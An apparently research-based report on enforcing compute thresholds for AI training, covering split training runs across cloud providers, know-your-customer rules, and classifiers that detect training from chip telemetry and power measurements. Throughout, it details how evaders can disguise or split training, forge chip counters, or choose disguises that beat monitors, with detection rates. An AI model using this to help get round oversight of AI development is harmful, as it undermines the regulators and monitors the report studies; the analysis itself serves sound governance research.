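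Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written soon after California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, predicts that compute thresholds will fail. It argues that anyone who wants to avoid a rule can split a training run into parts that each stay below the threshold. It considers progress in distributed training likely because large companies, start-ups, universities and Chinese developers would all benefit, but cautions that nobody yet knows whether training across thousands of sites will ever work.

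Mueller objects more broadly that AI computing is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require control over practically all networked computers, which is unrealistic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this as the strongest sceptical position in the literature. The argument goes too far for now, because AI chips are expensive and come from a few factories, whereas ordinary computers are everywhere. Distributed training also adds no chips to what a country already has. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele count about 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation in Europe at the start of 2026 and 1.4 million in the United States, and pooling all of Europe's would not narrow that gap. Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to stay relevant for the same reason.

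Much of the dispute depends on how much computing a dangerous model needs. Small sites are a very poor way to train a model that needs 10^26 useful FLOP. But if 10^24 or 10^25 is enough, Rahman's cheaper runs matter a great deal, and they matter more with each improvement in algorithms.

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. To keep the same level of assurance, monitors would have to shrink the 16-chip limit at the same rate, to about five chips after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Barnett cites estimates of the yearly improvement ranging from threefold to 60-fold.

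MIRI's proposed treaty would restrict research as well as chips, including research that improves distributed training. This would be difficult to enforce because the research needs few people and little equipment compared with a large training run. It would also conflict with the plans of governments that see distributed training as a way to catch up. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele want the EU to prepare its power grids and fibre networks for distributed training.

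## Splitting a training run across cloud accounts

An evader who can't buy or hide enough chips can rent them from a cloud provider. In 2023 the US government set out to make these providers report very large training runs. A customer who wants to avoid a report can divide a run among several accounts or providers.

### Customer checks and reports

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that cloud providers, like banks, verify who their customers are, monitor their accounts and report suspicious activity. This would apply to any customer whose computing approached a threshold, initially set near the amount used to train GPT-4. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can estimate a customer's total FLOP without seeing any code or data. On the assumptions used earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 84 million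 H100-hours.

US policy already pointed the same way. An executive order of January 2021 had told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify their foreign customers, because hackers were renting American servers. The October 2023 order added reports on foreign customers who train large models. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined the two in one proposed rule, which would have required American providers to:

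- collect every customer's name, address, payment source and internet addresses, and verify the identity of foreign customers
- identify anyone who controls a foreign customer or owns at least 25% of it
- demand the same checks from foreign companies that resell their services
- report within 15 days of learning that a foreign customer's job could train a large model useful for hacking

Each report would have included the estimated number of operations, the dates of the run and the type of chip. The rule treated deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge, so a provider could not have escaped the duty by refusing to look. Wilful violations carried up to 20 years in prison.

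The reports on training lost their legal basis when President Trump rescinded the 2023 order in January 2025. Two months later, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an online archive of AI policy, still listed the rule as proposed but not final, and there is no sign that the department finished it. The 2021 order seems to still be in effect, since a White House notice of March 2026 lists it and mentions no revocation. The department could therefore probably revive the identity checks without a new order.

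### Why a reporting line invites splitting

The word "structuring" comes from banking. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and some customers began to spread their deposits over several accounts or days to stay below that threshold. According to Egan and Heim, regulators barely enforced the reporting duty from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston then led banks to report far more transactions, and customers responded with more structuring.

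A customer can get around a computing threshold that each provider applies separately by splitting a training run among providers. If n providers each add up the customer's work correctly but don't compare records, the customer can use almost n × T of computing before anyone files a report, where T is the threshold. With nine providers and a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the customer could use nearly 9 × 10^26 FLOP.

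The 2024 proposal left this gap open. Each provider's duty depended on what that provider knew, and the section on training runs had no procedure for adding up work across providers. A provider that hosted a quarter of a run might have had no reason to suspect that the rest existed.

Splitting a run in time, by training a model partway with one provider and continuing with another, also costs much less than splitting it across many small sites. Each part runs at full speed in a large cluster, so the customer avoids most of the losses that Rahman found in distributed training. Because the extra cost is so small, deterrence depends almost entirely on the chance of detection and the penalty.

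The November 2026 rule on rentals by Chinese companies handles this somewhat better, because it counts linked data centres together. It also covers customers who train models on behalf of Chinese companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). But two unconnected data centres seem to get separate limits, even if they serve the same customer.

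### A method for detecting split runs

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that providers could catch split runs with records they mostly keep already. The provider first labels each job using three measurements: its total operations, its operations per second, and the speed of the links between its machines. A job counts as "training" if the customer declares it to be training or if all three measurements exceed their thresholds. If only one or two do, the job counts as "potentially training". Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10^24 total operations, a hundredth of the 2023 reporting threshold, so that the parts of a divided run would still exceed it.

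The monitor then adds up each customer's suspicious jobs over every possible period. It combines consecutive jobs, as well as simultaneous jobs that exchange more than a set amount of data. If the total exceeds the legal threshold, or the average speed exceeds a separate speed limit, the customer faces an inspection.

Suppose a customer uses five providers in turn for 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP each. Each provider sees a quarter of the reporting threshold, but the combined record totals 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP and triggers an inspection.

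The speed limit is meant to make evasion too slow to be worthwhile. Seferis and Fist assume that a developer wants to finish a frontier model within about 18 months. They consider an evader "effectively safe" if the run would take three years or more, since better models will exist by then. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, three years implies a limit of about 10^18 operations per second, which is the peak speed of roughly 1,000 H100s.

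| Evasion | Trace | Why the trace should remain |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs one after another | Total operations and average speed | Dividing the run changes neither |
| Jobs in parallel | Data passing between the jobs | Copies of a model must exchange updates |
| Training disguised as other work | Operations, speed and link speed | Fake activity can add to these but can't reduce them |

The method assumes that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, that these providers know their customers, and that they share records of large jobs with each other or with a regulator. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that this sharing is only partly in place. They see the obstacle as political, because the United States, the EU and China would have to coordinate.

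All of this is argument rather than experimental evidence. Seferis and Fist did not split a training run and try to detect it, and they give no detection or false-alarm rates. They also build on *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which Fist wrote with Heim, Egan and others, so the agreement among these papers is not independent confirmation.

Seferis and Fist's case against parallel splitting is the most outdated of their arguments. It relied partly on the small scale of the experiments at the time, which used four servers with eight H100s each. The Covenant-72B project has since trained a much larger model across as many as 20 sites at once. Seferis and Fist also expect the exchanges between sites to be large and regular enough to notice, even after a thousandfold reduction in traffic. Kryś and colleagues are less confident, as they think an evader could obscure the pattern. INTELLECT-1,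 a model that volunteers trained across continents, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Kryś and colleagues expect data volumes and internet addresses to help, but think detection will remain difficult unless providers share information.

### Where detection could fail

**Providers outside the scheme.** The totals include only work done with participating providers. *Governing Through the Cloud* says that detecting a run split across one provider's data centres is relatively straightforward, but that it is much harder with several providers. An evader could do most of the training with a provider that doesn't report. When the Commerce Department consulted on customer checks in 2021, some companies warned that its planned restrictions would push foreign customers to foreign providers. The 2024 proposal left out the foreign subsidiaries of American providers.

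Banking regulators have spent decades on the same problem, with help from two international bodies that have no equivalent in cloud computing. The intergovernmental Financial Action Task Force sets common standards and lists countries that fail to apply them, so that banks elsewhere treat customers from those countries with more suspicion. The Egmont Group links 166 national units that exchange financial intelligence.

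**Customers with several identities.** Seferis and Fist's procedure gathers the jobs of a single identified customer, so it never adds up the parts of a training run if apparently unrelated companies rent the computing for them. This evasion is easiest with jobs that run one after another, because the procedure doesn't check whether data passes between them. Egan and Heim note that shell companies have caused the same problem for FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit.

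Payments might reveal that the accounts are connected. Rahman suggests audits of organisations suspected of hiding purchases of computing, much as investigators of money laundering look for deposits split up to avoid reporting requirements. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $170 million, and shell companies would need a source for that money.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, write that the defence against structuring "collapses" if customers can disguise training from their own provider. Seferis and Fist reply that disguising a job doesn't make it smaller. This holds for their labels, which depend on size, but the same labels also catch innocent customers. A company that uses 2,000 rented H100s to answer its users' questions would exceed the speed limit and face an inspection. With a reporting threshold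 of 10^25 FLOP, the limit falls to about 100 H100s.

A more precise classifier could spare these customers, but a good disguise would then help the evader again. In tests on machines with at most eight chips, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier recognised most, but not all, of the disguised jobs.

The three-year delay also shrinks if better algorithms make training more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, as MIRI's treaty proposal also assumes, an evader who waited a year would need only a third of the operations. They could then finish in one more year without exceeding the speed limit, for a total delay of two years instead of three. Seferis and Fist want experts to review the thresholds regularly, but each reduction would subject more honest customers to inspection.

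### The burden on honest customers

The Commerce Department estimated that its 2024 proposal would cost between $271,000 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because the department didn't know whether the rule would affect 25 companies or 1,837. The higher count includes every American telecommunications reseller, most of which probably don't sell cloud computing. Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order* also predicted that the rule would cover a fairly narrow group of providers. In both cost estimates, processing reports from resellers and on training runs made up only about 9% of the total, while most of the cost came from identity checks on ordinary foreign customers.

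Egan and Heim's version would cost much less, since it covers only customers working at the scale of GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million. In response to the privacy objection, they argue that the provider needs only billing records. A threshold on chip-hours would work even with providers that offer "confidential computing", which prevents them from seeing a customer's data.

That answer doesn't fit the 2024 proposal as well. The proposal covered even free trial accounts, and it would have required providers to keep identity records for two years after an account closed. Reports on training runs would also have listed the internet addresses the customer used and the times of access.

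Sharing records among providers raises a different privacy problem, because the records would show competitors who is about to train a large model. Egan and Heim warn that antitrust law may restrict such exchanges, and ask the government for guidance. Seferis and Fist suggest replacing names with identifiers. But a customer's computing use can be added up across providers only if they all use the same identifier for that customer, so someone must keep the list that matches identifiers to names. A regulator seems better suited to keep it than a group of rival companies, some of which develop AI models themselves.

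Inspections would be the most intrusive part. Five jobs of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP could be one divided run or five separate models with the same total compute. To tell which, an inspector would need the customer's training records or the saved models. Seferis and Fist expect few inspections because few companies can afford frontier training. But their speed limit applies to anyone with about 1,000 H100s, and King's upper estimate of 9 million rentable H100-equivalents would be enough for thousands of such customers.

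### Making splitting an offence

Congress responded to structured deposits by making structuring a crime even when the money is legal. Prosecutors have to show that the customer divided the money to avoid the report.

The 2024 computing proposal's list of prohibited acts included false statements and helping others to break the rule, but not dividing a training run. A customer who described each part truthfully to each provider might therefore not have broken any rule.

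A separate offence of splitting a training run is less necessary where the law applies to the developer. The European and Californian thresholds count all the computing that goes into a model, regardless of how many providers supply it, so a developer who splits a run still has the same duties. The offence would add most where the provider has to report, because the customer would otherwise risk little by splitting the run.

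Intent to evade would be harder to prove than in banking, where few people have an innocent reason to split $30,000 into four deposits on the same day. AI developers often have good reasons to change providers, such as price or a shortage of chips, and they routinely resume training from a saved model. The law would also have to define a single run, including whether later training stages count towards it. Emails and contracts could show intent, but investigators would usually need an informant to find them.

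A duty to disclose might be easier to enforce. Before training began, the customer would tell each provider how much computing the model had already received elsewhere and how much more was planned. An honest developer has these figures anyway. An evader would have to lie in writing, and prosecutors can prove that a figure is false more easily than they can prove a motive. The duty would still have little effect on a customer beyond the reach of the courts, or on one that uses only providers outside the scheme.

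## Recognising training from a chip's own activity readings

A cloud provider that adds up a customer's training must know which jobs are training. Inspecting the code and data would usually show this, but honest customers would object and rival states would refuse. In June 2026 Rahman and Tajdari tested a less intrusive method that uses only measurements of how the chip behaves while running a job.

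### What the chip reports

Nvidia's chips have built-in counters that software can read. Rahman and Tajdari read nine of them once a second: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and data sent each way between the chip and its host computer. The readings reveal nothing about the model's parameters, the training data or the code. Collecting them doesn't measurably slow the chip, whereas an earlier method using a debugging tool makes programs take at least 13 times as long.

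The study covers 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. Training accounted for 867 runs, including 421 that were disguised, and inference for 352. The remaining 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

The classifier is a random forest, a set of 400 decision trees that vote on the answer. It takes a short window of readings, usually 30 seconds, and calculates 166 quantities from them, such as average power and how regularly the power rises and falls. It first checks whether the chip is doing AI work. If so, it uses patterns over time to distinguish training from inference. It does not use absolute levels of power and memory for this step, since they differ between chips and an evader could imitate them more easily.

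Patterns over time matter because a single snapshot can mislead. In a separate test on an H100, 101 of 286 non-training configurations had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range typical of training.

The classifier labelled 98.2% of windows correctly. This figure covers 1,396 runs, so it seems to include the disguised ones, but the classifier had already been trained on other runs with the same disguises. On undisguised work, it made no errors on new runs from chip models in its training data. When it was trained on eight chip models and tested on a ninth, it was still correct at least 99.4% of the time.

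That partly answers Scher and Thiergart's warning that a classifier might fail on a monitored state's own chips and software. But all nine chip models came from Nvidia, so the study included no chips from Huawei, Google, Amazon or AMD.

### Five rounds against the evaders

Rahman and Tajdari then acted as both evader and monitor. In each round they designed disguises that exploited weaknesses in the current classifier, then retrained it on the results. Over five rounds they produced 20 families of disguise. In the last round, the evader could also study the classifier's inner workings.

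After retraining, the classifier caught every disguise it had learned from. To test it on unfamiliar ones, Rahman and Tajdari left one family of disguises out of its training data and measured how often it caught that family. The ranges in the table run from the hardest disguise to catch in each round to the easiest.

| Round | Caught before retraining | Caught after retraining on other disguises only |
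|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, training on one chip | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, training on several chips | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5, evader can study the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

The classifier's mean accuracy on an unfamiliar family was 95.2% for the 18 families from the first four rounds and 92.2% for all 20. Its accuracy was below 90% on five families. Two were the attacks built against the classifier itself, at 87% and 43%. The other three came from earlier rounds, and the classifier caught one first-round family only 59% of the time, so an evader doesn't always need inside knowledge to have a fair chance.

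The averages overstate the monitor's performance because they give every family equal weight, whereas an evader would choose the disguise that works best. The perfect scores after retraining also depend on the monitor responding last. In practice, a monitor has to deploy a classifier first, and the evader then decides how to respond. The right-hand column better reflects that situation, and the middle column shows what can happen when a monitor doesn't keep the classifier up to date.

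Rahman and Tajdari call the fifth round a "disaster scenario for governance", comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its classifier. Under an agreement between rival states, this situation may be normal, because each government would want to examine a tool that could be used to accuse it of cheating, and would thereby learn how it works. The monitor could still keep the timing of its checks secret. Rahman and Tajdari ran only one round of this kind, and they leave open whether more rounds would make the classifier generally resistant or an evader with inside knowledge would always find a new weakness.

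The results for several chips are more encouraging for detecting large training runs, which need many chips. Chips that train a model together must exchange data, which gives an evader another pattern to hide. But no test used more than eight chips, and a run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days would need thousands. Rahman and Tajdari expect training to remain distinctive at that scale because the chips have to communicate even more. However, their disguises used only a standard software framework, so an evader who writes low-level code for the chip might hide training better.

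### What disguise costs

Inference needs only a forward pass, in which the model calculates an output from its input. Training adds a backward pass, which works back through the model to calculate how each parameter should change. The backward pass typically takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, according to Epoch AI. Training therefore takes about three times as much arithmetic as inference on the same amount of text, and Rahman and Tajdari estimate that it uses about three times as much energy. An evader can spread this energy use over a longer period or train less, but can't avoid it and still train the model.

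This makes disguised training less efficient, but it doesn't guarantee detection. A chip that trains slowly may use no more power than one busy with inference, and a power reading doesn't show how much text the chip has processed. The energy constraint would help a monitor more if the owner also had to declare how much text its models had processed. The monitor could then question a data centre that used enough energy to process twice the declared amount.

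In an example by Scher and Thiergart, making training resemble inference doubles either the time or the number of chips needed. On the assumptions used earlier, a run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days would then need about 7,800 H100s instead of 3,900, and the extra hardware would cost about $140 million. Rahman and Tajdari consider such overhead unworkable for frontier training, but did not measure how much the fifth-round attacks slow training. Scher and Thiergart think a state determined to break an agreement might accept a doubling. That seems right for a run of this size, since $140 million is a small sum for a government that considers the model important to its security.

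Disguising a workload can also increase power use elsewhere in the computer. Rahman and Tajdari connected a power meter to one desktop computer during 49 of the workloads. Apart from the AI chip, the computer drew 68–80 W during ordinary AI and scientific work and 180–230 W under some of the disguises. The chip's own readings did not show this increase.

Training is also becoming harder to distinguish from inference for reasons unrelated to evasion. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a problem and then learns from the ones that worked. Generating the attempts is inference, and it can take most of the time in each training step, according to the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026). *SortedRL* (2026) reports that it can use up to 70% of the computing resources when answers can be as long as 16,000 tokens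 (words or pieces of words).

A monitor that counts only the computing it recognises as training could therefore miss most of such a run, even if the developer hides nothing. If 70% of a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP looked like inference, the monitor would count only 9 × 10^24, just below the European threshold. Rahman and Tajdari do not list reinforcement learning among their categories of training, so nobody knows how their classifier would label it.

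A monitor also can't use the classifier to determine how large a training run is or which model it produces. The classifier is best suited to a rule like the one in MIRI's proposed treaty, which restricts training but not inference or other computing. Many of the rules that Baker and colleagues consider concern particular models, data and code, such as a requirement to test a model before releasing it widely. Checking compliance with those rules takes much more information than a label of "training" or "inference".

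### Why most alarms would be false

When violations are rare, even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. Let r be the share of workloads that are hidden training, d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate. Then

share of flags that are real = r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × a)

Rahman and Tajdari report a detection rate of 98.9% and a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, both for single 30-second windows. Suppose a monitor classifies one window from each of 100,000 workloads, and one workload in 1,000 is hidden training. The classifier would flag about 99 of the 100 training workloads and about 3,057 of the 99,900 others, so only about 3% of the flagged workloads would be hidden training.

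In the study, 97.4% of the flags were real because most of the runs were training. A monitor would see a similar figure only where training was already common. Catching every hidden run would still leave the share of real flags at about 3%. For half of the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, a thirtieth of the measured rate.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes the same problem in software that watches for computer break-ins. In its example, a small computer network produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them from intruders. Even if the software catches all 20, it can wrongly flag only about one in 100,000 harmless records if two thirds of its alarms are to be real. Axelsson expected that staff who mostly see false alarms would soon learn to ignore every alarm.

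The monitor can greatly reduce false alarms by waiting until it has flagged several windows, since an innocent job is less likely to trip the classifier repeatedly than once. The table applies this to the same example, assuming that errors in different windows are independent.

| Flags needed for an alarm | Hidden training caught | Innocent work flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One window | 98.9% | 3.06% | 3% |
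| Two in a row | 97.8% | 0.09% | 51% |
| Three out of five | Over 99.9% | 0.03% | 79% |
| Three in a row | 96.7% | 0.003% | 97% |

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used the three-out-of-five rule with a sensor outside the chip and got one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, though a rate based on a single alarm is very uncertain.

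Errors in successive windows are probably not independent, because an innocent job that resembles training in one window is likely to resemble it in the next. Rahman and Tajdari's results also suggest this. Lengthening the window from 5 seconds to as much as two minutes raised accuracy only from 98.15% to 99% at best. If the errors were mostly random noise, the extra data should have removed nearly all of them.

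The same problem can help an evader. In simulations of data centre power reported in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), some disguised runs looked legitimate in almost every window, so a full day of readings did not expose them.

If errors persist from one window to the next, it is better to judge each job once than to count flagged windows. Among 1,000 jobs with one hidden training run, the classifier would flag about 32, and an inspector could ask the owners to explain those instead of all 1,000. This filter is useful if the monitor has the right to ask and honest owners can show what their jobs were. The monitor can also move the classifier's threshold without retraining it. A regulator looking for a secret run would probably accept more false alarms, while a cloud provider would want fewer to avoid losing customers.

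### Readings the owner can't alter

All of these results depend on the readings being genuine. This is a fairly safe assumption in a rented data centre, where the customer controls only its own programs while the provider controls the host computer and collects the readings. The classifier is therefore closest to practical use with cloud providers.

An owner who runs its own chips is in a much stronger position. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) notes that even Nvidia's H100 has no tamper-evident way to record how its owner uses it, and that someone with control of the host can reset, forge or suppress its counters. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) adds that improving the classifier cannot help if the owner sends false readings. Forgery would also avoid most of the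 slowdown that comes with disguising a training run, because the training itself could run at nearly full speed.

Rahman and Tajdari say that a working system would need three protections:

- a protected way to read the counters, so that the owner's software can't change the values
- a signature on each reading from a key in the hardware, with safeguards against the reuse of old readings
- a check that the monitoring program and its classifier are the approved versions

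Together these amount to a hardware-enabled mechanism. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the open problem is now hardware security rather than machine learning. That is true only if the classifier holds up against evaders who can study it, and the 43% result gives reason to doubt that it will. Securing the hardware may also be slow, since Baker and colleagues warn that governments might have to replace chips that are not secure enough.

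Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence doesn't yet meet these requirements. It collects its readings through a program on the host computer, according to Nvidia. Proof that a chip is genuine doesn't show that the host passed the readings on unchanged.

Monfared and colleagues tested a method that doesn't rely on the counters. The monitor sends the chip a calculation that should take a known time, then checks the answer and how long it took to arrive. A late answer suggests that the chip was busy with something else, but doesn't show whether that other work was training. The method uses computing time and power, and they present the results as rough indicators rather than proof.

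## Recognising training from electrical measurements

Because owners can forge a chip's own readings, several researchers have tried to recognise training from the electricity that chips draw. The monitor attaches its own tamper-protected meter to a supply cable, so the measurements never pass through the chip owner's hardware or software. To mislead the meter, an evader has to change what the chips or their power equipment actually do. But the monitor must already know where the site is and have the owner's permission to install and guard the meter.

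### Why training has a beat

The thousands of chips in a large training run all pause at the end of each step to combine their results. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) explains that a chip can draw close to its maximum power while it calculates and close to its idle power while it exchanges data. Because the chips pause together, these swings add up instead of cancelling out. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a run on 50,000 chips that draws 35 MW while calculating and 7 MW while communicating.

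In many training runs, power draw falls about once a second, in the pauses between steps. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) presents a statistical model of training based on published measurements. The model has 0.5 to 1.5 steps a second, and power falls by about 30% in the pauses. The power draw of inference also fluctuates, but irregularly, because a data centre that serves many users adds and removes requests all the time.

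Choukse and colleagues describe power swings during training that range from more than one a second to one every few tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job.

### A fast probe on one chip

In September 2026 Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the supply cable of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded the current ten million times a second, for five seconds at a time. They ran 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier works in the same two steps as Rahman and Tajdari's. It chose the right class (training, inference or non-AI work) for 97% of recordings, even for models absent from its training data. Always guessing the most common class would have scored 55%.

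A single chip has no other chips to wait for, so this classifier relies on a different signal. At the end of each training step, the chip updates the model's parameters, which doesn't happen during inference. Memory speed probably limits that update, which makes the chip's power draw quieter than during the rest of the step.

Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways and made 680 more recordings. The table shows how often the classifier recognised the training, with 95% intervals across the 17 models.

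| Disguise | Caught by a classifier that had seen no disguises | Caught after it learned from the other three |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% |
| B | 74–92% | 100% |
| C | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| D | 30–74% | 48–88% |

Training the detector on other disguises helped, but it still often missed disguise D. Adding a rule that looks for the brief dip during a parameter update raised detection of D to 98–100%. Gargiulo and Kulp wrote that rule with D in mind, so the result is better evidence that a known weakness can be fixed than that the detector would catch a new disguise.

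Training a classifier on disguised examples can also cause false alarms. Kimpson tested two versions of this classifier on recordings of a much smaller model. The version trained on disguised examples caught all three runs that hid training alongside inference, but it also wrongly flagged every window in which the chip was processing users' prompts. The version trained without disguised examples wrongly flagged only 2.4% of those windows, but it missed one of the three hidden runs completely. The two studies used different recording equipment, which may explain part of the problem.

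Disguising training reduced its throughput by 28% to 69% on the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report the reduction. An evader would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chips to finish in the same time. On the assumptions used earlier, a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP would take 5,400 to 12,700 H100s instead of 3,900. Disguise D also changes only a small fraction of a model's parameters, so it is better suited to adjusting an existing model than to building a new one. This limitation helps little in enforcing MIRI's draft treaty, which also restricts further training of existing models.

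The owner may object that a fast probe could reveal secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that recovered a neural network's design and parameters from physical signals. A monitor could partly address this concern by sampling less often. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut the sampling rate by a factor of up to 256, the classifier's accuracy stayed between 92% and 97%.

### Following the beat at the site's meter

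Putting a probe on every chip would take thousands of probes for one large run, and Kimpson and colleagues doubt that monitors will often get such close access. In October 2026 they tested a method designed for a meter on the electricity supply to a rack or a whole site. Such a meter might take ten readings a second.

Kimpson and colleagues simulated a data centre in which one large job has 90% of the AI workload's peak power and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The owner declares that the large job is inference, and the monitor has to decide whether it is actually training. The simulated training follows Ko and Zhu's model, and the simulated inference follows a model that Kimpson and colleagues designed.

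A test for one fixed frequency works badly because the beat drifts. Every chip waits for the slowest one, so an overheated chip or a congested link slows the whole run, sometimes for hours. The better of two fixed-frequency tests caught 98% of five-minute recordings when the beat was steady, but only 23% when it typically wandered by 0.4 a second.

Kimpson and colleagues therefore follow the beat as it moves, with a method that engineers developed for sonar and astronomers later used to search for gravitational waves. They cut five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. For each frame and each frequency they calculate L, the logarithm of how strongly the power varies at that frequency compared with the median frequency in the frame. A computer then finds the best path through the frames, with one frequency per frame:

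score = (1/36) × max [sum of L along the path − number of frequency steps moved]

One step is a change in frequency of a sixteenth of a beat per second. A real beat stays strong from frame to frame, so a path that follows it accumulates a high L, which outweighs the penalty for a few steps. Inference fluctuations are strong at one frequency now and another a moment later, so a path that follows them is penalised for every jump. The monitor sets the alarm threshold so that 1% of recordings without a large training run exceed it.

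At that false-alarm rate, the tracker caught every undisguised run while the drift was no more than 0.4 beats a second, and 96% at the largest drift tested, 1.5 beats a second. A modest meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Averaging over a full second reduced detection just as much, because each reading then combined the high and low parts of a whole beat. Ordinary utility records are much too coarse because, according to Choukse and colleagues, utilities compare planned and actual use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes.

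These results come entirely from simulated power data. Ko and Zhu could compare their model with real data centres only in general terms, because companies keep measurements of whole sites private. The evidence for the inference model is even weaker, and the false-alarm rate depends on that model. The simulation may make training look harder to detect than it is, since simulated power falls by 30% in the pauses, compared with 80% in Jensen and colleagues' example.

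The tracker also searches only between 0.3 and 1.7 beats a second. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives a step time of one to ten seconds for large H100 runs, so some honest runs would fall below that range. The tracker might still detect a slow beat with abrupt edges, because such a beat leaves traces at multiples of its frequency. Kimpson and colleagues say that a monitor can search for slower beats by using longer frames.

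### What the best disguise costs

Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings. At 43 of those settings, the tracker still caught at least 95% of five-minute recordings. But the evader could hide 88% of recordings from the fixed-frequency tests without slowing the chips.

The most effective disguise, a variant tested separately, hid 73% of five-minute windows from the tracker. It doesn't slow the chips either, but the model learns less from each calculation. In a small experiment, a model with 30 million parameters needed 93% more computing to learn as much as it did with ordinary training. After Kimpson and colleagues optimised the settings for both kinds of training, the disguised kind still needed 81% more.

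If the same loss applied to a large run, the cost would be close to the doubling that Scher and Thiergart think a determined state might accept. The 93% figure comes from one A100 and a model thousands of times smaller than the leading ones, so the loss in a frontier run could be larger or smaller. An evader who searched longer might also find a disguise that causes a smaller loss.

### How evidence accumulates

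A large training run lasts for weeks, so the monitor doesn't have to decide after a single five-minute window. It also shouldn't raise the alarm at the first suspicious window, because a day contains 288 windows, and with a 1% false-alarm rate per window an innocent site would trip the threshold about three times a day.

Kimpson and colleagues combine the windows instead. For each one, the monitor works out p, the share of innocent windows that score at least as high. It converts p into a multiplier,

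e = 1 / (2√p)

and multiplies these together as the windows come in. The alarm sounds when the running product passes 1,000. A window that scores higher than 99% of innocent ones has p = 0.01 and multiplies the product by 5. A window at the median has p = 0.5 and multiplies it by 0.71.

For an innocent site, the multiplier averages exactly 1, so if the windows are independent, the chance that the product ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however long the monitoring lasts.

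Suppose one window in four of a disguised run has p = 0.01 and the rest sit at the median. Every four windows multiply the product by about 1.8 (5 × 0.71³), and the alarm sounds after roughly four hours. If only one window in ten has p = 0.01, every ten windows multiply the product by about 0.2, so it shrinks towards zero. The alarm would probably never sound, even though suspicious windows are ten times as common as at an innocent site.

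The same thing happened in the simulations. Kimpson and colleagues generated 200 day-long runs for each of two disguises and recorded how many the test had caught after a given time.

| Time watched | Disguise that needs 93% more computing | Disguise that needs 267% more computing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 44% | 68% |
| 6 hours | 75% | 100% |
| 24 hours | 87% | 100% |

An evader caught on the first day of a 90-day run has done about 1% of the work. But 13% of the runs with the better disguise went undetected that day, and for nearly all of these the evidence did not grow on average, so the test would not catch them however long the monitor watched. On average, 73% of windows were hidden, but the share varied widely between runs. In 15 of the 200 runs, no more than 2% of windows stood out, close to the 1% at an innocent site.

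The 13% is probably too low for a skilled evader. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the evader knows the detector and its threshold, so it could check in advance whether a run was likely to escape. A better detector would help the monitor somewhat. When Kimpson and colleagues added up the evidence from all possible paths instead of using only the best one, the share of windows caught under this disguise rose from 28% to 36%.

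The test wrongly flagged only 3 of 2,000 innocent sites in a day. If a monitor watched 1,000 innocent sites and five hidden runs with the better disguise, it would flag about four of the hidden runs and one or two of the innocent sites. That is a manageable number of inspections, but real false alarms may be less independent than simulated ones. For example, a machine with a regular cycle that runs for weeks could cause the same innocent site to be flagged repeatedly.

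### Harmless loads with a similar beat

The tracker detects a regular schedule, whatever the chips are calculating. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five workloads that don't train a model, including a non-AI program with a training-like cycle and inference requests that arrive at regular intervals. They also tested three classifiers that use more features than the tracker, and each labelled at least 97% of these recordings as training.

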